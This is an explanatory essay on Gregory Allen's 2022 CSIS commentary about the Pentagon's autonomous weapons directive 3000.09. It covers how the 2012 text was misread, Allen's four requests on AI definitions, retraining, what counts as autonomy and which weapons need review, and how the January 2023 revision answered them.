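# Gregory Allen's 2022 CSIS commentary on the Pentagon's autonomous weapons directive

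## The 2012 directive and how it was misread

DoD Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", is the United States Department of Defense's policy on weapons that can choose and attack targets by themselves. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed the fifteen-page directive on November 21, 2012, and it was the first national policy on such weapons to be published. In June 2022, as the department prepared to revise it, Gregory C. Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published a commentary titled *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. Allen argued that the directive's wording neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a person to approve each attack, and that many people, including senior officers, believed otherwise.

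A DoD directive is an internal order. *DoD Directives Program* (2012), the department's rulebook for such documents, defines a directive as one that sets policy, assigns responsibility and delegates authority, and leaves procedures to lower-level documents. Directive 3000.09 binds every part of the department, including the military departments, the Joint Staff and the combatant commands. It does not bind the CIA, a gap that Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) criticized because the agency had carried out its own drone strikes.

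### Who selects the target

The glossary of the Department of Defense's 2012 directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, classifies weapons by the operator's role in selecting targets. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention" from an operator. A human-supervised autonomous weapon system is a subtype that an operator can stop before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

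A semi-autonomous weapon may automate many of the steps around that one human decision. It may find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and steer itself to the target at the end. The category also includes "fire and forget" missiles that lock on after launch, on the theory that sound tactics will probably leave only the selected targets in view when the missile's seeker switches on. Mark Gubrud of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which opposes autonomous weapons, criticized this part of the directive in ICRAC's *US killer robot policy* in September 2013. He argued that such a missile is autonomous after launch, whatever its label, and that the directive leaves open what an operator must do to "select" a target.

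People outside the Pentagon mostly describe human control of weapons with three phrases that do not appear in the directive. A person is "in the loop" if the weapon cannot attack until that person has picked the target, "on the loop" if the weapon attacks by itself while that person watches and can stop it, and "out of the loop" if the weapon acts with no human input. Human Rights Watch matched these phrases to semi-autonomous, human-supervised and autonomous weapons respectively. The match is imperfect because the directive's "autonomous" also covers weapons with a person on the loop.

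The 2012 directive requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This cannot mean that a person must approve each engagement, because the standard explicitly covers autonomous weapons, which by definition engage targets without further human intervention. If approval were required every time, no autonomous weapon could meet the standard. The directive also sets up a review in which officials must confirm that the design of such weapons meets the standard, and under that reading the review would have nothing to approve.

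The directive's actual requirement is looser. A US government white paper of August 2018 described "appropriate" as a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of a single weapon. The Phalanx, for example, is a shipboard gun that senses incoming missiles and responds automatically. People use their judgment when they decide to switch it on and while they watch over it, but nobody authorizes each burst. Gubrud thought the appropriate level might be as little as deciding to send a robot on a mission and let it choose what to attack. Human Rights Watch asked whether one operator overseeing a dozen supervised weapons would satisfy the standard, a question the directive leaves open.

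### Out of scope, exempt, or subject to review

The 2012 directive's rules, including the human-judgment standard, do not apply to cyberspace systems for cyberspace operations, unarmed unmanned platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand (by laser or wire, for example), mines or unexploded ordnance. Allen listed cyber weapons as "exempted" from the senior review. He was right that they did not need that review, but this was because the 2012 text excluded them from the whole policy.

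An exempt weapon is in a different position. It must meet the judgment standard and the directive's testing rules, and it goes through the ordinary process for acquiring weapons. It skips only the extra review by top officials. The directive exempted:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, whatever kind of force they apply. If such a weapon is aboard an unmanned platform, its design must prevent it from selecting and engaging new targets by itself when communications fail.
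- Human-supervised autonomous weapons for the local defense of manned installations and manned platforms against "time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning attacks that come very fast or in great numbers. These weapons may not select people as targets.
- Autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, such as some forms of electronic attack.

The condition about lost communications is the closest the directive comes to requiring that a person select the target. But it applies only to weapons that skip the review, and the department may build weapons that don't meet it if they are approved.

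Any other autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon needed the senior review. Three officials had to approve it: the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition, Technology, and Logistics, and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's highest-ranking officer. They had to approve it twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Before development they had to make sure of five things:

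- the design allowed appropriate levels of human judgment;
- the weapon would finish an engagement in the time its commander intended, or else break off or ask for more human input;
- its safeguards minimized the chance or the consequences of failures and loss of control;
- plans existed to test it under realistic conditions, enemy countermeasures included;
- lawyers had completed a preliminary review.

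A system had to pass six more checks before fielding: demonstrated performance on the judgment standard, working safeguards, test results, training and doctrine, an interface that trained operators could readily understand, and a full legal review. The three officials could ask the Deputy Secretary to waive every requirement except the legal review in cases of "urgent military operational need", though the directive did not define "urgent".

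The distinction between exempt and non-exempt weapons could be odd. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 text, gives an example in *NOTEWORTHY* (2023), his annotations for the Center for a New American Security. A supervised defensive system such as the Navy's Aegis was exempt on a crewed ship but required senior approval on an uncrewed one.

The review procedure was still unused in 2019, when a department spokesperson told reporters that "to date, no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". Breaking Defense (2023) later reprinted the statement and gave two possible explanations: no program had combined the features that trigger the review, or some program had obtained a waiver.

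### The moratorium that was not one

Two days before Carter signed the directive, Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, a report calling for a worldwide ban on fully autonomous weapons. The group responded to the directive in an April 2013 news release, writing that it in effect "constitutes the world's first moratorium on lethal fully autonomous weapons" and that for the time being it required a human being "in-the-loop" for decisions about lethal force.

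Human Rights Watch explained its reasoning in the longer review, which it wrote with a Harvard Law School clinic. It took the third exemption as the basic rule, so that autonomous weapons could use only non-lethal force. On that reading, the senior review is a "waiver" of the rule, and the Deputy Secretary's power to set requirements aside is a loophole within that waiver. The directive was also due to expire after ten years, which made the supposed ban temporary.

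Human Rights Watch read the directive with some care, describing the approval route accurately and conceding that the policy left open the possibility of lethal autonomous weapons. The sentence introducing the exemptions only assigns weapons to an approval procedure, although the exemptions resemble a list of permissions because they set out what each kind of weapon "may be used" to do. Weapons on the list go through ordinary channels, and under the next paragraph the others need approval from the three officials. The directive does not forbid the department to develop those others, and it uses the word "waiver" only for cases of urgent need. A military service could have applied to build a lethal autonomous weapon the day after Carter signed, which is hard to reconcile with a moratorium. Nothing in the text supports the claim about a human in the loop.

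The directive's ten-year limit was a standard administrative rule unrelated to weapons. Under the department's 2012 rulebook, officials had to review every issuance before its fifth anniversary and then reissue it, certify it as current or cancel it. Any issuance not reissued within ten years would expire unless an official granted an extension. The rulebook contains the same clause, with its own expiry date of September 26, 2022. Directive 3000.09 followed this template, with an expiry date of November 21, 2022. When Gubrud asked, a department spokesman confirmed that the expiry date was routine and told him that the policy was "not a moratorium on anything".

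In May 2017, an administrative revision (*Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Change 1) removed the directive's expiry clause, but the Pentagon's general rules still set a deadline. The Department of Defense's *DoD Issuances Program* (2016), as amended in 2019, required staff to process newer issuances for cancellation on their tenth anniversary unless someone approved an extension. So the Pentagon had to act on the directive by 2022, whether or not anyone thought its content was out of date.

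### A prohibition from the inside

In *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Lauren Kahn, a research analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a second confusion. She writes that the scope and purpose of the senior review were unclear inside the department, and that some leaders took it for a de facto barrier to developing autonomous systems at all. She calls this confusion "oppositely directed" to that of Human Rights Watch. Both groups thought the directive stopped the department from building these weapons, which Human Rights Watch welcomed as a pause that might lapse and these leaders saw as a standing obstacle.

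Kahn names none of these leaders, so the evidence has to come from public remarks. *The Pentagon's 'Terminator Conundrum'* (Perlongo, 2016) quotes Robert Work, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, who told the New York Times in October 2016 that for decisions over life and death "there will always be a man in the loop". Work was describing the Pentagon's vision for its future weapons and did not cite the directive, but a listener could easily take such a promise from the department's second-ranking official as a statement of the rules. In 2021 two Army officers, whom Allen later quoted, did attribute such a requirement to existing policy.

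The directive was also hard to use. Scharre points out that the 2012 text did not tell a program office where to send a request for review, and that the acquisition process did not require programs to check whether they needed one. An official who did not know how to get approval might well assume it would be refused, though this is an undocumented inference. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020), a handbook for the senior review was in preparation by December 2020. It was reportedly still in preparation eleven months later.

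### Corrections before Allen's

In November 2012, some of the press took the directive to mean that humans would always stay in control, as in Reason's *Pentagon Says Armed Drones Will Always Be Under Human Control*. Critics challenged this interpretation from the start. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, replied to such reports that same month in Duck of Minerva's *Parsing the DoD's Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (2012). She doubted that the document was so clear-cut. She wrote that "appropriate levels of human judgment" left a lot open to interpretation, and that the definitions allowed for autonomous weapons that no human could override. Gubrud (2012) went further in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, written six days after the signing. He read the directive as a presumption that the United States would develop and use such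 weapons.

Carpenter and Gubrud wrote as critics of the policy, but the plainest correction came from the Congressional Research Service, a neutral body that briefs members of Congress. The first version of its two-page primer, by the analyst Kelley M. Sayler, is dated March 27, 2019. "Contrary to a number of news reports," the *Defense Primer* (2019) states, "U.S. policy does not prohibit the development or employment" of lethal autonomous weapon systems. Sayler also corrected the claim, which she wrote "is often reported", that human judgment over the use of force requires manual human control of the weapon. She wrote that it requires broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon.

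The November 2021 edition of the *Defense Primer* still contained both corrections. Allen's central claim had therefore been available to Congress, in nearly the same words, for more than three years before he published it.

The primer also touched on how to treat weapons that change after testing, an issue Allen would press. The directive required new testing after any change to a weapon that had finished its initial operational tests, and Sayler took this to include changes that result from machine learning. The 2012 text did not settle whether such a change would also send an approved weapon back to the three senior officials.

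### The announcement of an update

At a symposium in Washington on May 17, 2022, Michael Horowitz, the first head of the Pentagon's new Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, suggested that the directive might be revised. FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* (2022) reported his remarks that directives need "a certain relook every 10 years" and that this was a good time to account for a decade of change in AI. The directive predated the department's ethical principles for AI and the offices that now ran its AI work. Horowitz also confirmed that no part of the department had yet triggered the full review. He proposed no specific changes, according to Air Force Times' *Time is now to reconsider autonomous weapons rules, Horowitz says* (2022).

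A week later, in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Updated autonomous weapons rules coming for the Pentagon*, he was more definite and discussed a revised directive that the department planned to release later that year. The article attributes the timing to the ten-year standard, not to any technological breakthrough. It also misreads the directive, reporting that the US military operated no autonomous weapons under the directive's definition. That definition includes human-supervised systems such as Phalanx-type defenses, which had been in service for years.

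Horowitz played down the idea of a large rewrite. He said his office started from the view that the directive's "fundamental approach" was still sound. He called it "entirely plausible" that some updates and clarifications would help, but declined to detail them. He noted that the document reflected the Pentagon of 2012. Its senior review still required the signature of an Under Secretary for Acquisition, Technology, and Logistics, a post the department had since split in two.

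## What Allen argued in June 2022

In April 2022, CSIS appointed Allen to run a new project on AI governance. He had previously been director of strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, where he oversaw its AI strategy and developed mechanisms for governing the technology (CSIS, 2022). In his commentary on the directive, published about two months after the appointment, he wrote that the Pentagon needed, more than anything, to make clear to its own research and development organizations what the directive did and did not say.

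### The colonel and the general

Allen opened with two officers who, in his view, had the policy wrong. One was Colonel Marc Pelini, then division chief for capabilities and requirements at the Joint Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems Office, which works on defenses against small drones. In February 2021 Pelini said on a teleconference that for now the military lacked "the authority to have a human out of the loop". He said existing department policy required a human "within the decision cycle at some point to authorize the engagement". Allen wrote that Pelini "is simply wrong", because neither the directive nor any other department policy contains such a requirement.

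The quotation comes from a Pentagon news release, reprinted in ASDNews' *DOD Official Discusses Unmanned Aircraft Systems, Human Decision-Making, AI* (2021). According to its opening paragraph, "rules of engagement" still required a human in the loop, a detail that Allen left out. These rules are the orders that govern when forces may shoot. They are separate from the directive, which only requires people to obey them, and a commander can require human approval for a weapon that the directive would allow to fire by itself. So counter-drone crews may have been under such a rule in 2021. But Pelini himself cited department policy, and Allen was right to correct him on that point.

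Pelini's first sentence is easier to defend than his second. If by "out of the loop" he meant a gun that fires with nobody watching, he did lack the authority, because such a gun needed senior approval that no one had sought. But his reason was mistaken. The policy allowed a weapon to fire without a human authorizing each engagement if three officials gave permission.

The case against General Mike Murray is much weaker. Murray, the four-star head of Army Futures Command, spoke on April 22, 2021, at a law-of-war conference that his command held with West Point's Lieber Institute (2021). Allen quoted him as saying that when an attack could kill a person, "you have to have a human in that decision-making process".

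Breaking Defense's *Artificial Intelligence, Lawyers And Laws Of War* (2021) has the fuller remarks. Murray introduced the sentence with "Where I draw the line", and he thought his line was "well within our current policies". He was claiming, correctly, that policy permits his position, and it's hard to read him as claiming that policy requires it. He also limited the line to attacks on people. For attacks on unmanned platforms, he asked whether a human in the loop was even necessary, and he said of automated fire that "in many ways we do this already". His examples were C-RAM, a gun that shoots down rockets and mortar shells over bases, and the automatic mode of the Patriot missile. According to Warrior Maven, he had told a CSIS webinar three months earlier that he was not sure any human could keep up with a drone swarm.

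Murray's limit is close to the 2012 exemption for supervised defensive weapons, which also excludes selecting people as targets. He didn't mention that a weapon beyond that limit could still go ahead with senior approval.

The reporter made the plain error in the article, stating after Murray's quotation that having a human in the decision is "official Defense Department policy". Allen quoted that statement separately and corrected it, writing "It is not." The same outlet, Breaking Defense, had reported the rule accurately two years earlier in *Fear & Loathing In AI* (2019). In that article, Scharre called the human-in-the-loop reading "a common misconception", and Pentagon spokesperson Elissa Smith recommended against indicating that the department had set requirements in those terms.

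That leaves one colonel and one news article as Allen's evidence for the confusion he calls widespread in his title. The confusion was probably real, since Kahn described something similar among the department's leaders in 2023, but Allen's examples don't show how widespread it was.

### A gun that defends a base

Allen found it remarkable that an officer developing counter-drone technology thought policy forbade him to use autonomy for applications that were "expressly exempted from the senior review requirement". Allen did not say which applications were exempt or under what conditions.

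Suppose the Army wants a radar-guided gun to protect a crewed base from drones. If a soldier picks each drone and the gun does the tracking and aiming, the gun is semi-autonomous and exempt. Pelini believed he could go no further than this. Now let the gun pick the drones itself while the soldier watches. It has become a human-supervised autonomous weapon, and under the Department of Defense's 2012 text it remains exempt if it meets four conditions:

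- An operator can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, including when the weapon malfunctions.
- The gun does not select people as targets.
- Its job is local defense against an attack that is time-critical or that comes in overwhelming numbers.
- It protects a fixed installation with people in it, or else it sits aboard a crewed platform and protects that.

A swarm diving at the base clearly meets all of these conditions. The gun then goes through ordinary acquisition, where the human-judgment standard and the testing rules still apply.

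Fairly small changes in circumstances take the gun out of the exemption. A single drone that circles at a distance taking photographs may not count as a time-critical or saturation attack. If the gun is at an unstaffed radar site or on a robotic vehicle, it has no crew to protect. A gun truck in a convoy may defend itself, but the 2012 wording does not obviously let it defend the trucks around it. In any of these cases the Army would need senior approval, though the directive would not forbid the weapon.

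A jammer is a simpler case, because the exemption for non-lethal, non-kinetic attacks on equipment doesn't require a supervisor. An office like Pelini's could have developed a jammer to attack drones with nobody in or on the loop, and without seeking approval from the three officials, so Pelini was wrong about this case on any reading of his words.

Allen's claim holds for the central cases, which are presumably what he had in mind, since Pelini had been talking about swarms of hundreds or thousands of drones. But it does not cover everything a counter-drone office might want to build, and a program manager who took Allen's sentence at face value could miss a required review. The exemption also does not guarantee that nobody will be killed, because a system barred from selecting people as targets can still mistake a crewed aircraft for a missile. In 2003, Patriot batteries in automatic mode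 killed three American and British pilots by mistake.

Horowitz later told Defense One (2023) that his office wanted the exemptions to read clearly as exemptions from review and not as "a list of what you can or can't do". The 2012 text was unclear on this point, but that can't explain why Pelini, a specialist, made his mistake. Supervised base defense is on the list, so someone who read the list as a complete set of permissions would have found the gun there. Perhaps Pelini was repeating the usual shorthand without having the text in mind.

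### Eleven requirements and no applicants

Allen wrote that under the directive, an organization that wants to develop an autonomous weapon must either qualify for an exemption or pass an "incredibly rigorous" senior review. In that review, he wrote, three top officials certify that the weapon meets "11 additional requirements" beyond the law, the department's safety standards and its AI ethics principles.

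The count of eleven is right, with five items before development and six before fielding. The word "additional" is harder to defend. Human judgment, safeguards, testing and legal review come up at both stages, so the eleven items cover only seven subjects. Other paragraphs of the 2012 text also impose all seven on every weapon within its scope. The exempt base gun needs an interface its crew can understand, trained operators, realistic tests and a legal review, just as a non-exempt weapon does. The senior review adds a requirement that three of the most senior people in the department satisfy themselves on these points before development and again before fielding. That is a serious bureaucratic burden, but how much technical rigor it adds depends on what evidence the officials would demand, which the 2012 text mostly leaves to them.

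Allen thought the fact that "no DOD organization has even tried" to get through the review was better proof of its rigor. His factual claim seems correct. Horowitz had said in May 2022 that no part of the department had triggered the full review, and the Congressional Research Service wrote that September that no weapon had gone through it.

The inference from that fact is weak, because nobody might have applied for at least three other reasons. One is that nobody wanted such a weapon. The Congressional Research Service wrote that no weapon had been through the review because the United States was not developing lethal autonomous weapons. The Breaking Defense reporter who covered the matter in 2019 came to a similar view after at least eight years of talking to officers and officials, all of whom wanted AI to help people and not replace them. The Pentagon's statement to him that no weapon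 had "been required to undergo" the review also fits, since it suggests that no program had reached the point of needing review, not that the review had led programs to give up.

Another reason is the confusion that Allen himself described. A developer who believes that policy forbids autonomous weapons won't apply for permission to build one, however easy it might be to get. To the extent that Allen was right about this misreading, the lack of applicants is weaker evidence that the review was rigorous. Developers who did know about the review might not have known where to apply, since, as Scharre pointed out, the text didn't say.

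A third possibility, with the least evidence behind it, is that some weapons received waivers. Smith gave her 2019 statement when the reporter asked whether the waiver clause could mean that secret programs already included lethal AI. He took her answer as a no. Strictly speaking, though, a weapon with a waiver would not have been "required" to undergo the review, so her wording leaves the question open. However, a waiver request had to come from the same three officials who ran the review, and there is no public report of one. The department was later less forthcoming. When campaigners asked in January 2023 whether any weapon had been through the 2012 process, an official said he could not comment on individual systems, according to Human Rights Watch (2023).

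Lack of demand is the best documented of these explanations. The difficulty of the review may have reduced demand if managers avoided designs that would need three signatures, but the absence of applicants is not enough to show that it did.

### Why a small update

Allen welcomed Horowitz's suggestion in May that large changes were unlikely. He argued that the existing policy takes into account that dozens of militaries already use some kinds of autonomous weapon, such as missile defenses. It also leaves room for new kinds if technology or rivals' behavior makes them desirable, for example if Russia deployed AI-enabled lethal autonomous weapons in Ukraine. He added that neither the Pentagon nor the congressionally chartered National Security Commission on AI saw a need for a broad rewrite. Allen assumed that the United States should keep the option of building these weapons and asked whether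 the directive managed that option well. He did not engage with arguments for a ban.

The directive did need some updates. It still named an under secretary whose post no longer existed, though the Congressional Research Service had read the provision since at least 2020 as requiring either of the two successors. In May 2021, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks also issued a memo applying the AI ethics principles to "AI-enabled autonomous systems", a new term that no department policy defined.

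Horowitz, the responsible official, already meant to do two of the things Allen asked for. About a month after first hinting at an update, Horowitz named the outdated offices and the new AI initiatives as "good places to start", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon identifies early focus areas for autonomous weapons policy update*.

### The four requests

Allen then set out four issues for the update to settle. He thought the questions about AI and retraining required changes to the policy itself, but that clearer guidance would be enough on what makes a weapon autonomous and which weapons need review.

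**What "AI-enabled" means.** People have used the term "AI" for very different things. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue counted as AI in 1997, but better chess programs are now considered ordinary software. When the US military calls a system AI-enabled, Allen wrote, it almost always means that the system uses machine learning, which fails in different ways from ordinary software. Russian manufacturers also use the term for automated weapons without machine learning, which complicates diplomacy. Even in American usage, the term doesn't specify how much of a system depends on AI. Allen imagined the F-35 fighter program using machine learning to improve one of the aircraft's many sensors, and asked whether the whole program, at more than $8.5 billion a year, would then count as building AI-enabled weapons. He wanted a formal definition and a statement of whether and how machine learning affects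 the senior review.

The 2012 directive implies that machine learning does not by itself determine whether a weapon needs review. None of its categories mentions machine learning; they depend on who selects the target, what kind of force the weapon uses and what it is defending. A better sensor would not change the F-35's category as long as the pilot still chose the targets. The missing definition mattered more for the ethics principles, because under Hicks's memo the undefined term helped decide which systems had to follow them.

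Allen asked whether an autonomous weapon would have to go through the senior review again every time its machine learning model was retrained. If so, he wrote, an already formidable barrier might become "an insurmountable one". A machine learning model is the product of a learning algorithm and a set of training data. Developers update it by retraining it on new and usually larger data that better reflect current conditions, and its performance can fall if they are slow to do this when conditions change.

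The 2012 text only partly answers this. It requires new tests after a change and forbids commanders to modify an exempt weapon so that it falls outside the exemptions, unless they get approval. Retraining the base gun to recognize more types of drone would therefore require new tests but no senior review, whereas retraining it to pick out people would require both. The text does not specify whether changing a weapon that the three officials have already approved requires another review.

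Allen proposed that the officials approve the retraining process instead of each updated model. They would judge how developers produce new training data and test updated models, and they would list in advance the new features that would trigger another review. He compared this to how regulators handle software updates in cars. He didn't discuss the risk of approving a weapon whose later behavior the officials had never examined. A fault that the agreed tests missed could reach the field under an approval given to an earlier model. Much would depend on the list of triggers, and Allen left its contents to the department. Still, reviewing every update twice at that level would probably mean fielding outdated models, which is also a safety problem.

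Under the directive, a weapon counts as autonomous only if it can select and engage targets by itself. Allen illustrated this with Harpy, a decades-old Israeli drone. In autonomous mode, it circles over an area for up to nine hours, listens for signals that match its library of enemy radars, and attacks the source. Nobody approves the target, and traditional software is enough for the task. Allen contrasted this with a 2020 remark by Mike White of the Pentagon's hypersonics office, who wanted future missiles to use autonomy and AI to "optimize flight characteristics". That is autonomy in guidance and navigation, which falls outside the directive's definition. But foreign governments could misunderstand such remarks, which Allen thought especially dangerous for missiles that might carry nuclear warheads.

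An episode from 2019 supports Allen. The Army's ATLAS program advertised for technology to let ground vehicles "acquire, identify, and engage targets" three times faster than the manual process. Headlines about killing machines followed, although the Army insisted that a person would always make the decision to fire. Horowitz, then a professor, complained to Defense One (2019) that it was unclear what would count as an autonomous weapon "even under the existing DoD directive".

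Harpy and the hypersonic missile are easy to classify, but the fire-and-forget missile is harder. The 2012 directive calls it semi-autonomous although it finds its target after launch, and Allen quoted that definition without comment. Gubrud's objection about what it takes to "select" a target challenges the definition itself, so guidance about the existing wording might not resolve it.

Finally, Allen drew a simplified diagram of which weapons must go through the senior review and which are exempt, and suggested that the department publish something similar in a handbook alongside the new directive. The department was reportedly already writing a handbook, which the Congressional Research Service still described as in progress in September 2022, but it was meant to guide senior leaders through a review. Allen wanted a handbook that would also help developers work out, before any official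 was involved, whether a weapon needed review.

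## How the January 2023 directive compares with Allen's four requests

Deputy Secretary Hicks approved a new version of the directive on January 25, 2023, seven months after Allen's commentary. It is 24 pages long, up from 15, but Horowitz told reporters that it was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense's *DoD's update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI's 'dramatic' future role* (2023). Allen got most of what he wanted on two of his four issues. The new text explains much more clearly which weapons need senior review, and it sets a test for when a modified weapon needs another review. It is less clear about what makes a weapon autonomous, and it doesn't define "AI-enabled".

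### AI duties without a definition

Allen had also asked whether machine learning affects the senior review, and the Department of Defense answered mostly by implication. Under the 2023 directive, any AI in an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must follow the department's five ethical principles for AI and its 2022 plan for putting them into practice. Testers must verify that the AI is robust and that developers can rapidly reprogram the weapon's "autonomy algorithms" on new data. Each stage of the senior review also includes an AI check. But whether a weapon uses AI still does not affect whether it needs the review.

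That gives a workable answer to Allen's question about the F-35. If the program used machine learning in one sensor, the ethical duties would apply to that capability rather than the whole aircraft.

Kahn credits the update with "a clear distinction between AI and autonomy" that the 2012 version lacked. The directive's structure supports her, since autonomy triggers the review and AI brings separate duties. But the distinction is hard to apply because the directive doesn't define AI. The glossary lists AI only as an abbreviation, and for "robust AI" it refers the reader to another document. If an American company built its own Harpy, again with conventional software, the weapon would be autonomous under either version of the directive. It's unclear whether the weapon would also have to meet the AI duties, because the directive doesn't specify whether such software counts as AI.

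In December 2024, the Department of Defense defined an AI-enabled system as one that operates, "in whole or in part, using AI". The definition appears in *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a testing manual that cites the directive as part of its authority. Under that wording, a single sensor that uses AI would make the entire F-35 AI-enabled, which is presumably the result Allen wanted to avoid. However, the manual governs testing and doesn't change which systems need a senior review.

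The department also now uses "AI" more broadly than Allen described. He wrote that the term almost always meant machine learning, but the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) counts "complex programming rules" as AI too.

### When retraining needs a new review

Under the 2023 text, a modified weapon needs the full review again, before development and before fielding, if its algorithms, intended missions, operating environments, targets, or likely enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. The difference must also be large enough to put the weapon outside the scope of that approval. In his line-by-line annotations, *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), Paul Scharre calls this addition "particularly consequential".

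Smaller changes still require new tests, as they did in 2012, to check that critical safety features have not degraded. The service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more testing.

Suppose the officials have approved a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. Its vision model recognizes one type of mobile missile launcher, the approval covers desert operations, and no operator picks the individual launcher. The developers then retrain the model on several thousand new images of the same launcher in the same kind of desert. The missions, environment and targets have not changed, so the munition needs new tests but almost certainly no new senior review.

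If the developers then retrain the model to attack supply trucks as well, the intended targets differ substantially. Unless the original approval anticipated trucks, the munition needs a new review, even if the rest of the software is unchanged.

Harder cases fall between these two. The new images might show the launcher in a snowy forest or under a new type of camouflage net. The enemy might bring in a newer launcher that looks slightly different. Each of these changes affects one of the five factors, but the directive doesn't specify how much difference is substantial.

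It is also unclear whether "algorithms" in the directive means learning algorithms or the models they produce. Retraining usually changes only the model. The requirement for rapid reprogramming would have little point if every retrained model counted as a new algorithm and had to go through two rounds of senior review, though a strict reader could argue for that interpretation.

Allen proposed a slightly different scheme, in which each approval would cover a retraining process and carry its own list of triggers. The directive's five factors apply to all weapons. Officials don't have to write approvals the way Allen proposed, but they could, because the scope of the first approval determines what falls outside it. The 2024 manual comes closer to his idea, at a lower level. Test plans must state when, how and how often developers train the models, and program managers must set criteria that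 trigger more testing after fielding.

The directive also does not name who decides that an earlier approval still covers a retrained weapon. It requires programs to document a finding that a weapon belongs to an exempt category, but not a finding that a modified weapon remains within an earlier approval. This gap is a good example of why Human Rights Watch asked for more clarity about who determines when a review is necessary.

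### What counts as selecting a target

The definition of an autonomous weapon is essentially the same as before. The department did change two supporting terms, with mixed results.

The Department of Defense's 2012 glossary defined "target selection" as the "determination" that a target "is to be engaged". The 2023 version changed this to the "identification" of a target for engagement. The new wording is not obviously clearer, because a determination is a decision, whereas identification could mean mere recognition. The directive also allows a semi-autonomous weapon to identify potential targets by itself, so the same word now describes both a task the machine may perform and the choice the operator must keep, and only the words "for engagement" distinguish the two.

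The new definition of "specific target group" is much more useful. The 2012 text used the term without explaining it, so it was unclear whether an operator could "select" every tank of a certain model within fifty miles and call the weapon semi-autonomous. Under the 2023 text, the operator can't, because a specific target group must be a discrete set of potential targets, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and not a general class or a particular model. Scharre writes that the term had caused considerable confusion and considers this the most significant clarification in the directive.

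It also partly addresses Gubrud's complaint about fire-and-forget missiles. A missile fired at a known formation is semi-autonomous, while one sent to hunt for any tank of a given model is autonomous. But the directive still relies on sound tactics to ensure that the right formation is in view when the seeker switches on.

Allen had also worried that outsiders would mistake autonomous navigation for autonomous attack. The 2023 directive does not explicitly address this concern, so a foreign reader still has to infer from the definitions that a hypersonic missile is not an autonomous weapon merely because it optimizes its own flight path.

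### The flow chart and the working group

On the scope of the review, Allen got more than he asked for. He had suggested a diagram in an accompanying handbook, and the Department of Defense put a full-page flow chart in the directive itself. The chart has four questions, and a yes to any of them sends the weapon into ordinary acquisition:

- Is the weapon intended only for semi-autonomous use, or is it not substantially different from one that has already passed senior review?
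- Is it an operator-supervised weapon that attacks only equipment and defends crewed platforms or staffed installations against time-critical or saturation attacks?
- Is it an operator-supervised weapon that attacks only equipment and defends remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles or vessels?
- Does it apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment?

If the answer to every question in the chart is no, the weapon goes to senior review, and if the officials refuse approval, the department may not develop or field it. Someone in Colonel Pelini's job could use the chart to see that a supervised gun defending a staffed base from a swarm is exempt from this review.

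The directive also clarifies when the review applies. For a major program, formal development begins at Milestone B, when the department commits to engineering a product. Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, even as a prototype. Horowitz stressed that the directive does not cover science and technology work, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023). A laboratory can therefore build and try out an autonomous weapon without seeking approval from the three officials.

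A program that is unsure of its status can now ask the new Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, whose members come from the policy, acquisition, research, testing, legal and AI offices and from the Joint Staff. The group advises on whether a weapon needs review and what problems a review might raise. It also supports the senior officials who conduct the review, but does not make the decision. Horowitz described its job as putting "the paper package together", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Program managers also now have a place to send requests for review, the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, which Horowitz ran.

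The group gives this advice only on request, and staff who wrongly believe their program is exempt might never ask. The documentation requirement is meant to catch such cases. Scharre compares it to a box that staff must check during acquisition, which forces them to consider whether their program needs a review.

The Department of Defense does not appear to have published a handbook on the directive. In 2025 it did publish two long guidebooks for testers, one on autonomous systems and the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). The first summarizes the directive in about a page, covering the definitions, the reviewers and the working group but not the exemptions. A tester who read only that summary could conclude that every autonomous weapon needs senior approval, which is close to the confusion Allen wanted a handbook to clear up.

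### Other changes

Several of the remaining changes made the rules looser.

| Matter | 2012 directive | 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before development | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, technology and logistics; Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; Vice Chairman |
| Approval before fielding | The same three officials | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; Vice Chairman |
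| Checks in the review | Five before development, six before fielding | Seven at each stage |
| Supervised defense of crewed platforms | Exempt if the weapon is aboard | Also exempt if the weapon is elsewhere on a network |
| Supervised defense of uncrewed vehicles | Needs review | Exempt if the weapon attacks only equipment |
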